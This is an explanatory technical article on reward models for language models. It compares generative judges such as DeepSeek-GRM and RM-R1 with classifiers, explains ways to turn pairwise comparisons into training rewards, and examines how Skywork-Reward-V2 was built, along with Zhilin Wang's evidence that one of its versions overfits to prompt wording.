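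The idea of having a reward model write out its reasoning predates 2025. Prometheus, from 2023, is a language model that grades answers against a rubric the user supplies. Its successor, Prometheus 2, scored well below ArmoRM on RewardBench. Generative verifiers, from 2024, score a solution by the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the solution is correct. NVIDIA also tried the idea that year, but its model did worse when it wrote a justification first.

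By early 2025, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had produced models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1. The same method can train a model to judge preference pairs, because the dataset records which answer was preferred and a program can check the model's verdict against it.

### DeepSeek-GRM's principles and votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which is built on Gemma 2 27B. The model takes a prompt with one or more answers. It writes principles for judging answers to that prompt, then a critique, and finally a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

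A small experiment had suggested that good principles improve a model's judgments. GPT-4o scored 76.1 on RewardBench's Chat Hard section without principles and 75.9 with principles it wrote itself. When the team kept only the principles that had led to a correct verdict, GPT-4o reached 77.8, and Gemma 2 27B rose from 59.1 to 68.0. Selecting principles this way requires knowing the right answer, so it wouldn't work in practice, but the result gave the team a reason to train a model to write better principles.

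Training had two stages:

1. An older DeepSeek model judged each example three times. The team fine-tuned Gemma on the correct judgements and dropped examples where all three were correct, because they were too easy. For some examples it put the right verdict in the prompt, but the critiques then sometimes skipped the actual checking, especially on reasoning tasks.
2. The model practised on 237,000 examples with reinforcement learning. It earned 1 for scoring the best answer above all the others and −1 otherwise. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average.

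Much of the preference data was familiar, including UltraFeedback, OffsetBias, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preferences and Skywork's cleaned pairs.

In use, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers up to 32 times, in shuffled order, and add up the scores. Suppose three judgements give answers A and B scores of 7 and 6, 6 and 6, and 5 and 8. B wins by 20 to 18. DeepSeek also trained a classifier, which it calls a meta reward model, to predict whether a written judgement is correct. If this classifier filters out the third judgement, A wins by 13 to 12.

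A single sampled judgement scored 67.9 on average across RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE. Voting over eight judgements raised the average to 70.6, and voting over 32 raised it to 71.0, so most of the benefit of plain voting came from the first eight. Filtering the 32 votes raised the average to 72.8, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o.

The most useful comparison is with an ordinary Bradley–Terry classifier that the team trained on the same backbone with the compatible preference data:

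| Test | Classifier | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 83.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 | 77.4 |

The classifier scores higher on three of the four rows, even when DeepSeek-GRM uses 32 votes. DeepSeek-GRM does better on safety, where the classifier scored close to chance. Writing out principles may help a model apply what it has already learned about harm. However, DeepSeek-GRM was also trained on about a million general instruction examples that the classifier was not, which may explain part of its advantage.

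In the paper's overall averages, the classifier scores 68.6 and a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement scores 69.9, but these averages may contain a mistake. The RewardBench totals for the paper's two classifiers don't match their section scores and seem to have been swapped. If the section scores are right, this classifier's RewardBench total is 87.1 instead of 81.7, which raises its overall average to 70.0, about the same as DeepSeek-GRM's.

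DeepSeek-GRM was weakest on code. It got 50.1% on PPE's programming questions, no better than guessing, while the classifier got 68.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers pick up hidden features of correct solutions, whereas a generative model has to reason well enough to find the error. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer for reference, its accuracy on PPE's checkable questions rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, because it could compare an answer with a solution that it often couldn't produce itself.

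### RM-R1 solves the problem first

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to produce that missing solution themselves. RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem and then checks both answers against its own solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. In both cases, it then names the better answer.

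The team at the University of Illinois and its partners started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For about 8,700 pairs of answers, they had stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explain why the chosen answer was better, then fine-tuned the Qwen models on these explanations. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A second family of RM-R1 models started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so the team went straight to reinforcement learning.

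Reinforcement learning alone raised the 32B Instruct model's RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.5. Rubrics, the split between chat and reasoning, and distillation each added another 0.6 or 0.7 points, bringing the score to 91.4. Each of these smaller gains is about the size of the test's standard error.

A better test of reasoning is to train the same backbone on the same data to name the winner without writing anything first:

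| Qwen 2.5 32B trained to | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the better answer | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Reason, then name it (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

Reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench but added 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The training method may explain part of these gains, since the model that only names the winner had ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

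Chen and colleagues illustrate the value of distillation with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer only lists 11 symptoms, while the other explains the disease and describes seven. A model trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation gave relevance the most weight and preferred the list. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, wrote that vision loss and painful skin lesions were not typical symptoms, and chose the second answer, which was marked as better.

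In this example, RM-R1 reached the expected verdict partly through a medical mistake, and its training gave it full reward anyway. Sickle-cell disease can damage the blood vessels of the eye, and vision problems are a recognised complication.

### Rubrics as unit tests

RM-R1 generates a rubric for every chat prompt, while *LMUnit* (2024) lets developers write, inspect and reuse the criteria. These criteria are modeled on unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. Each test is a statement or question in ordinary language, such as whether a medical answer mentions side effects. A model scores the answer on each test, and the total is a weighted average of those scores.

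A developer can see which tests lowered an answer's score and can change how much each test counts without retraining the scorer. ArmoRM offered something similar, but only for the 19 attributes in its training data.

*LMUnit* found that using the same general tests for every prompt, with learned weights, worked significantly better than writing new tests for each prompt, because good prompt-specific tests were hard to generate.

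DeepSeek's results help to explain this. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, they did not raise its average score. When it used principles from DeepSeek-GRM, it scored 78.1 on Chat Hard, two points higher than without any. DeepSeek-GRM was trained to write principles that led to correct verdicts, and its average score fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. Principles written for a single prompt can help, but a model probably has to be trained to write useful ones.

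### Results by kind of task

RM-Bench shows most clearly where reasoning helps. These accuracies come from Chen and colleagues, and the last column covers the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer.

| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, version 0.1 (classifier) | 69.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 91.9 | 54.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B (classifier) | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 | 44.8 |
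| GPT-4o (prompted judge) | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 58.7 |
| RM-R1 32B, Instruct | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 70.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled from R1 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 76.7 |

The distilled RM-R1 beats INF-ORM by 26 points in mathematics and 17 in code, but by only 8 in chat and less than 1 in safety. It also depends far less on style. INF-ORM scores slightly higher when the right answer looks more impressive (91.8 to 89.5), but 32 points lower when the wrong answer does.

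The distilled RM-R1 scored 83.9 overall. INF-ORM, the best of the earlier 70-billion-parameter classifiers, scored 70.9 in Chen and colleagues' table and 75.4 in the table from Liu and colleagues at Skywork, so RM-R1's lead is between 8.5 and 13 points.

RewardBench had hidden this weakness in classifiers. Skywork's first 27B model scored 96.1 on RewardBench's Reasoning section but only 54.7 on RM-Bench's mathematics. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point to one cause in *HelpSteer3-Preference*: RewardBench's correct mathematical solutions give the final answer in a box, while its wrong ones give it under a heading, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart without doing any mathematics.

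On RMB, which tests everyday helpfulness and harmlessness, the distilled RM-R1 scored 69.8, slightly below INF-ORM's 70.5, while the Instruct version scored 73.0. R1's reasoning traces made the reward model better than the Instruct version at mathematics, but not at judging everyday requests. DeepSeek saw the same pattern in R1 itself, which scored 95.6 on Reasoning but 73.3 on Safety in a test on 300 RewardBench examples.

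A model's size also affects whether writing out its reasoning helps. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the two 7B versions of RM-R1 scored 69.2 and 73.9, below the 77.5 of Skywork's first 8B classifier. The 32B versions scored 81.2 and 81.5. A small model's written reasoning may contain too many mistakes to help.

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers that were often thousands of tokens long. A Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier with only 3 billion parameters came first overall with 74.9, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4. The team reports that most classifiers reach only around 70% in mathematics, while generative models exceed 90%. Their table also shows an advantage for generative models in mathematics, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash has a large one, with 90.2%. GPT-4.1 got 78.4% and Claude Opus 4 got 80.1%,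 close to the small Skywork classifier's 78.7%.

The team also inserted single errors at different positions in long answers. Answer length affected the generative models' accuracy more than the classifiers', and the position of the error affected both.

### Two more judges, and better data for classifiers

Meta trained two judges in a similar way. EvalPlanner (*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and learned from a small set of synthetic examples. For *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and turned even prompts without a checkable answer into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. Their model learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was judging against that reference.

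The 70-billion-parameter versions did well on RM-Bench, where J1 scored 82.7 and the better EvalPlanner version scored 82.1. On JudgeBench they scored only 60.0 and 56.6, against 70.2 for INF-ORM, according to the Skywork table. An 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 42.0, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a single pair. One likely reason is that JudgeBench shows a judge each pair in both orders and gives no credit for contradictory verdicts. A classifier that scores the answers separately can't give contradictory verdicts.

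NVIDIA's results are a reason for caution about reward models that write out their reasoning. For HelpSteer3-Preference, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers, and the final dataset has 40,476 samples. It covers general requests, science, code in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed relevant degrees for the science part and software work experience for the code part. They could search the web but not use language models, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice.

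Ordinary classifiers trained on this data, with Llama 3.3 70B as the backbone, scored 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench. They scored within two points of the distilled RM-R1 on RM-Bench without writing out any reasoning, although they had more than twice as many parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 classifier did about as well, with 82.6 and 73.4. Much of the apparent advantage of reasoning in early 2025 therefore came from comparisons with classifiers that had poor training data.

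NVIDIA also trained generative reward models on HelpSteer3 and reports that they outperformed its classifiers. So reasoning still seems to help when the data is good, but less than the comparison between RM-R1 and INF-ORM suggests.

### What a written judgement costs

A generative reward model runs its network once for every token it writes. Chen and colleagues tried limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgement and found that accuracy kept improving as the limit rose. In reinforcement learning, a policy may write millions of answers, so judging them with long reasoning takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek names efficiency as the main obstacle to large-scale use of its model in training.

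Some of the waiting is avoidable. Eight judgements can run in parallel, so they take little longer than one. Chen and colleagues also propose that the policy write its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the current one. If each step takes a minute, a round then takes one minute instead of two. This saves time but doesn't reduce computation, and the policy writes each batch before it has learned from the previous one.

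*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, a reward model that reduces computation by writing out its reasoning for only some examples. It first generates several quick answers in parallel with different sampling settings. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark examples needed only the quick answers.

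On RM-Bench, E-GRM scored 70.1 with a 7B Qwen backbone and 76.4 with a 14B one. RM-R1 scored 70.2 and 76.1 with backbones of the same sizes, so skipping the long reasoning barely affected the score. But a model's repeated judgments can agree and still be wrong. A model that always prefers the longer answer will choose the same answer every time, and E-GRM would then skip the reasoning that might have exposed the mistake.

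A judge that reads two answers together may favour whichever comes first. RM-R1 prompts the model to ignore the order, which may or may not work. DeepSeek shuffles the answers before each vote. Judging every pair in both orders is more reliable but takes twice the compute.

Generative judges can also be awkward to use for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues found that judges scoring answers one at a time often gave several the same score, which left no single winner. Models fine-tuned to choose between two answers could fail to return a usable choice when given four. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Critic did so in 68.8% of cases.

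### Turning comparisons into training rewards

Training a policy requires a numerical reward for every answer, but a judge like RM-R1 only picks the better of two answers. The usual workaround is to compare each new answer (A) with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict "A" as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *RRC* that this works badly because the judge writes its reasoning first. Once it has explained why A is better, it gives the verdict "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly better or far better.

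In one comparison, a classifier and a generative reward model were trained on the same data with the same small Llama backbone. The generative model was clearly better at choosing between answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for training a policy.

Their remedy is to let the generative model do only what it is good at. It compares the policy's answers to the same prompt with one another, and each answer's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

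$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. Here is an example with four answers:

| Answer | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage | Wins against the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
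| Fourth | 0.01 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With probabilities, the policy learns only to avoid the fourth answer. With wins, it also learns that the first is better than the third.

The judge's verdicts can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *RRC* therefore repeats each comparison several times and picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes to 0, B beats C by 4 to 1 and C beats A by 3 to 2. The ranking A-B-C contradicts four votes, C-A-B six and B-C-A eight, so A comes first. OpenAssistant had used a similar voting rule to combine its volunteers' conflicting rankings.

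Using these rewards instead of probabilities raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3% and its score on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, from 52.9% to 57.3%. However, consistent rankings always produce the same spread of wins, so four nearly identical answers get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, just as four very different ones do. The policy may therefore learn from differences that hardly matter.

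The other drawback is the number of comparisons, since eight answers form 28 pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried comparing each answer with a few fixed reference answers, which takes 16 comparisons for eight answers and two references. *RankBuffer* adds some of the policy's own judged answers to its scale of reference answers, and its judge compares new answers with each other only if they fall in the same interval on that scale. It nearly matched the strongest *RRC* method while using less than half as many tokens for judging.

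*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with rubrics. Its judge compares every pair of answers on each criterion, which gives each answer a win rate per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the current answers well and doesn't merely repeat another criterion. An answer earns a high reward if its win rates are close to the best in the group and far from the worst.

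With eight answers and five criteria, this takes 140 requests, or 280 if each pair is judged in both orders. The resulting policy averaged 63.0 on four chat tests, compared with 56.1 for the best method that scored answers separately. Applying the same formula to separate scores gave 57.9, so most of the gain came from comparing answers. Putting all the criteria for a pair into one request reduces the total to 28 requests and gave 62.2, which seems the better trade-off.

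The sizes of these gains need the same caution as UltraRM's, because *RankBuffer* and *MatrixReward* each used the same language model to judge answers during training and to grade the final tests.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Training rewarded DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 only for their verdicts. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and when it is, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning came before the guess.

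*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often this mismatch occurs. In mathematics, a correct final answer almost never followed invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one. When models chose between two answers, they often picked the right one but gave a flawed critique. Training a judge model on whether its verdicts are correct therefore gives a much weaker signal than training a model on whether its final answers to mathematics problems are correct.

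In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. They used GPT-5 to split the written justifications in HelpSteer3 into separate points, usually three to seven per pair. Each model then listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched them one to one with the human points. A model's rationale consistency is the share of human points that its reasons match.

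One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters telling people to play a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred the second set of ads. They noted that the first set left out the product name, used hashtags and went over the limit, and that the second never mentioned playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set, but o3 found three of these four points and o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

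The two models had similar accuracy on the full test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of 19 models found only about 40% of the reasons that human annotators gave. That figure probably understates how well the models reason, since they get no credit for valid reasons the annotators didn't write down. The paper calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety that term usually means that a model hides its real goals during training, and nothing here suggests that intent.

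To train a better judge, the team at Alibaba's Qwen group multiplied two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k,$$

where $H$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of matches among the first $k$ reasons. Suppose there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match. The reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0, however good the reasons are.

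This judge scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points higher than a judge trained the same way on verdicts alone. Training on verdicts alone had made the model's reasons less like the experts'. The combined reward reversed that decline, raising rationale consistency from 25% to 37%. When the team used the judge to train a policy, the policy's creative writing score on Arena Hard v2 improved by 7%. Creative writing has no answer to check, so this is some evidence that better reasons also help outside mathematics and code. However, the method requires someone to write the reasons down, and few public preference datasets contain any.

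## How was Skywork-Reward-V2 built, and how far can its scores be trusted?

Skywork kept the plain classifier and worked on the data while other teams were training reward models to reason. On 2 July 2025, Liu and colleagues published Skywork-Reward-V2, eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs that others had made public into a collection called SynPref-40M, and trained seven of the eight models on the 26 million pairs that passed its checks. Skywork's first dataset had about 80,000 pairs.

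The checks mattered because adding public data didn't help. The team trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven tests. The best dataset, a mixture that the Allen Institute made for a small language model, gave 69.4. UltraFeedback gave 68.8, and RLHFlow's Preference 700K, which contains UltraFeedback, gave 68.7. Training on all the datasets together gave 68.9, half a point less than the best one alone.

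### Gold labels from people with tools

Language models first attached five notes to each pair: the kind of task, how objective the question was, how controversial it was, which qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging the two answers. People who checked these notes on 500 pairs accepted 96.2% of the task labels and 87.4% of the objectivity labels, and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5. About three quarters of the pairs counted as objective.

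Fewer than 20 trained annotators, with help from some of the paper's authors, then decided which answer was better. They followed task-specific rules and could use a search engine and strong chat models, including OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1. They began with objective, uncontroversial pairs, and for many of these a language model had already judged each answer correct or incorrect. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide, such as those where the user's request was vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words.

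The team calls the results gold labels. They are human labels in a looser sense than InstructGPT's, because a person was often checking a language model's judgment. Annotators followed the guideline attached to each pair instead of their own taste. This makes the labels more consistent, but the team concedes it may leave out minority preferences.

The number of gold labels is unclear. The Skywork team writes that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, but also reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 in total. At that rate, people labelled less than half a percent as many pairs as the models trained on. At the reported 10 to 70 cents per pair, the labelling would have cost at most about $82,000.

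### Silver labels and the search for mistakes

To get more use out of the gold labels, the team worked in rounds. In each round, it trained a reward model, tested it on gold pairs and looked for unlabelled pairs whose prompts and attached notes were similar to those of the pairs the model had done poorly on. Language models then produced the silver labels for these new pairs, with up to eight similar gold examples in the request to show them how people had decided.

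The reward model's confidence determines how many similar pairs to fetch. Let $p$ be its probability, from the Bradley–Terry formula, that the answer people preferred is the better one. The number of neighbours is

$$k = \begin{cases} \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5, \\ 8 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For $p = 0.7$, the formula gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the search fetches three neighbours. For $p = 0.4$, the model has the pair in the wrong order, and the search fetches eight.

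| Score difference | Probability $p$ | Neighbours fetched |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 4 |
| −0.41 | 0.40 | 8 |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 8 |

A pair brings in at most four neighbours if the model orders it correctly and eight if it doesn't, whether the mistake is narrow or confident.

Skywork had done nearly the opposite with the adversarial safety pairs in its first dataset, dropping the ones that an early model got wrong. This time a person had checked the label before the search began, so if the model disagreed with it, the model was more likely to be wrong.

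The team tested the labelling methods by applying them again to gold pairs:

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

Guided language models matched the gold labels more often than unaided people did. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the annotators who made the gold labels also used language models.

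### Two reward models filter the rest

The rounds produced fewer than a million pairs. The team filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically. It trained a "gold" reward model only on pairs that people had verified, and used it alongside the best reward model from the earlier rounds. The team kept a pair if the gold model agreed with its original label and either the other reward model or the language-model judges did too.

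About 14 million pairs failed the filter. For an experimental model known as 40M, the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs and trained on them together with the 26 million that passed. If a public dataset had marked answer A as better and the filter rejected that label, the 40M model was trained to prefer B.

A later check supports this approach, even though it sounds reckless. People agreed with the original label in 86% of sampled pairs that the filter kept, and with the swapped label in 92% of those it flipped. When the team filtered with two of its 2024 reward models instead, agreement was 71% and 60%.

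If those samples represent the whole collection, the original public labels were right only about 59% of the time:

$$\frac{0.86 \times 26 + 0.08 \times 14}{40} = 0.587.$$

After filtering and flipping, the same calculation gives 88%. An error rate of 41% in public preference data would explain much of why adding more of it had helped so little. But the team warns that not every discarded pair was wrong, and that it lacked the money to examine the flipped pairs thoroughly.

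### Eight small models

The table compares the new models with INF-ORM, the previous best open reward model. PPE has two columns, one for human votes and one for questions with checkable answers.

| Model | Average | PPE votes | PPE checkable | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 |
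| V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 85.2 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| V2 Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 89.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 90.3 | 68.3 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| V2 Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 93.0 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 93.4 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 81.6 | 80.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 93.7 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
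| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 96.4 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 86.4 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 88.6 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 96.0 | 89.3 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average score than INF-ORM, which is about 40 times its size. The 40M model beats INF-ORM by almost 15 points.

Much of the improvement comes from scoring answers less on style. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer looks more impressive, INF-ORM scored 54.0, the Qwen3 8B model 70.1 and the 40M model 93.5. In RMB's best-of-N test, the 40M model reached 86.4%, compared with 61.5% for Skywork's older 27B model. The new models compared least favorably with INF-ORM on RewardBench 2's Ties section, where each question has several right answers. The smallest model scored 34.0, and even the Llama 3.1 8B model's 81.2 was below INF-ORM's 86.2.

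In the project's README, Liu and colleagues recommend the Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 26 million pairs for most purposes. They call the version trained on 40 million pairs experimental and advise using it only for research or other non-production work. The Qwen3 models have an Apache 2.0 licence, and the Llama models have Meta's own licence.

The scale of the scores has changed again. On Skywork's apple-sharing problem, the new Llama 3.1 8B model gives the correct solution 23.0 and the wrong one 3.59, so a wrong answer now has a positive score.

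### What the curation added

The team trained reward models on the data available after each round of an early collection of 16 million pairs. It averaged their scores on six tests, which didn't include RewardBench 2 because it didn't exist yet.

| Training data | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered, without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
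| Filtered, with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered and flipped, without human guidance | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered and flipped, with human guidance | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels barely improved performance, but 290,000 pairs curated with human guidance were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best 70-billion-parameter one.

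Flipping the discarded pairs added four points at the end when human labels had guided the filter, but only 0.3 points when they hadn't. Reversing labels helps only if the filter can identify which ones are wrong. The team ran the version without human labels through the labelling rounds but not the large-scale filtering that followed, so the comparison is incomplete.

In a smaller experiment on the first round alone, labels from language models without human guidance raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human curation added 2.3 points, and showing the language models similar gold examples added another 0.9.

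Human labels weren't automatically useful either. In a separate comparison, annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The language models' notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and chat models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

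The three sets were not perfectly matched. Reward models trained on them before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could reflect that mismatch alone, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. An annotator who can look up a disputed fact or check a solution with a stronger model produces a better label than one who has to guess.

The Qwen team at Alibaba had tested scaling with less curation about six weeks earlier. Its WorldPM project trained on raw preferences from public forums, where readers' votes decide which answer counts as better. Liu and colleagues summarise the main result as that WorldPM improved with scale on objective questions but not on subjective ones. Skywork did not adopt WorldPM's reliance on raw labels, but it did adopt its large training batches of 10,240 pairs, which saved about 35% of Skywork's training compute.

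Skywork's results with uncurated data partly agree with WorldPM's. With curated data, however, the Llama 3.1 8B model improved on human votes too, scoring 77.3 to INF-ORM's 64.2. This suggests that WorldPM's limit on subjective questions may have come from noisy labels rather than the questions themselves. The two projects used different data, backbones and tests, so the comparison can't confirm this.

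The team gives a sample budget of $50,000 for developers who want to copy the method: 50,000 gold labels at 50 cents each, 500,000 silver labels at 5 cents, and several million filtered pairs at 1 cent. The gold and silver labels alone cost $50,000, so filtering three million pairs would bring the total to $80,000, which is still cheap for a company but not for most university groups.

### Wang's doubts

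The strongest criticism came within days from a competitor, Zhilin Wang, lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, he wrote that he had at first wondered whether reward modelling was essentially solved. If the scores were as good as they looked, nobody needed to train another Bradley–Terry or generative reward model.

Wang then began to doubt the scores. Skywork hadn't released the data and, as far as he could tell, had no plans to. It also hadn't trained any policies with the new reward models in its July paper. And the gains were large on every test, even though scores on the different tests had previously been only weakly correlated. Skywork itself reported a correlation of 0.03 between scores on PPE's human votes and on RewardBench 2.

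Uniform gains are weaker evidence than they seem. Earlier models that did well on one test were hardly more likely to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.03), but a better model could still do well on both. For a later version of the paper, the team combined the verdicts of all the language models it had used as annotators. This ensemble also scored well on every benchmark, from 75.7 on PPE's votes to 93.9 on RewardBench, with an average of 86.0. A classifier trained partly on such judges' labels could plausibly inherit their broad ability.

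The size of some gains is harder to explain. PPE's votes come from thousands of ordinary Chatbot Arena users, who often disagree. A reward model that the team trained on 100,000 other Chatbot Arena votes predicted 69.4% of PPE's votes, while the 40M model predicted 79.8%. InstructGPT's trained contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, although they judged different material. Either the curated data captured majority taste unusually well, or some of it closely resembled the test data.

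RewardBench 2 is the newest of the tests and a fairer comparison, because the Allen Institute released it only in June 2025. Wang points out that nearly all the prompts and answers in the other tests had been public since October 2024. The new models still beat the best earlier classifiers on RewardBench 2, but by much less than on RM-Bench. The Llama 3.1 8B model led by 7.4 points on RewardBench 2 and 17.4 on RM-Bench, and the Qwen3 8B model by 1.5 and 7.2. The tests have different formats, so the margins aren't strictly comparable.

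### The five repeated letters

Wang did not have the training data, so looked for signs of overfitting in the models' behaviour. JudgeBench has 154 multiple-choice knowledge questions, and each prompt ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times (KKKKK for K). Wang deleted that instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still gave its letter once, so a reward model that judged the substance should have scored about the same.

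| Model | Original | Instruction removed | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 21 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 9 |
| First generation 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | about 8 |
| First generation 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 9 |

All five models lost accuracy, and the 40M model lost more than twice as much as any other. The test has only 154 questions, so each is worth 0.65 points. The 40M model lost 14 more questions than the Llama model trained on 26 million pairs. Chance could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

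The two models have the same backbone and differ only in the 14 million flipped pairs. Those pairs had raised the 40M model's score by almost six points, but without the instruction it scored three points below the other model. The 40M model therefore seems to have learned something about the wording of these prompts from the flipped pairs, the pairs Skywork had examined least.

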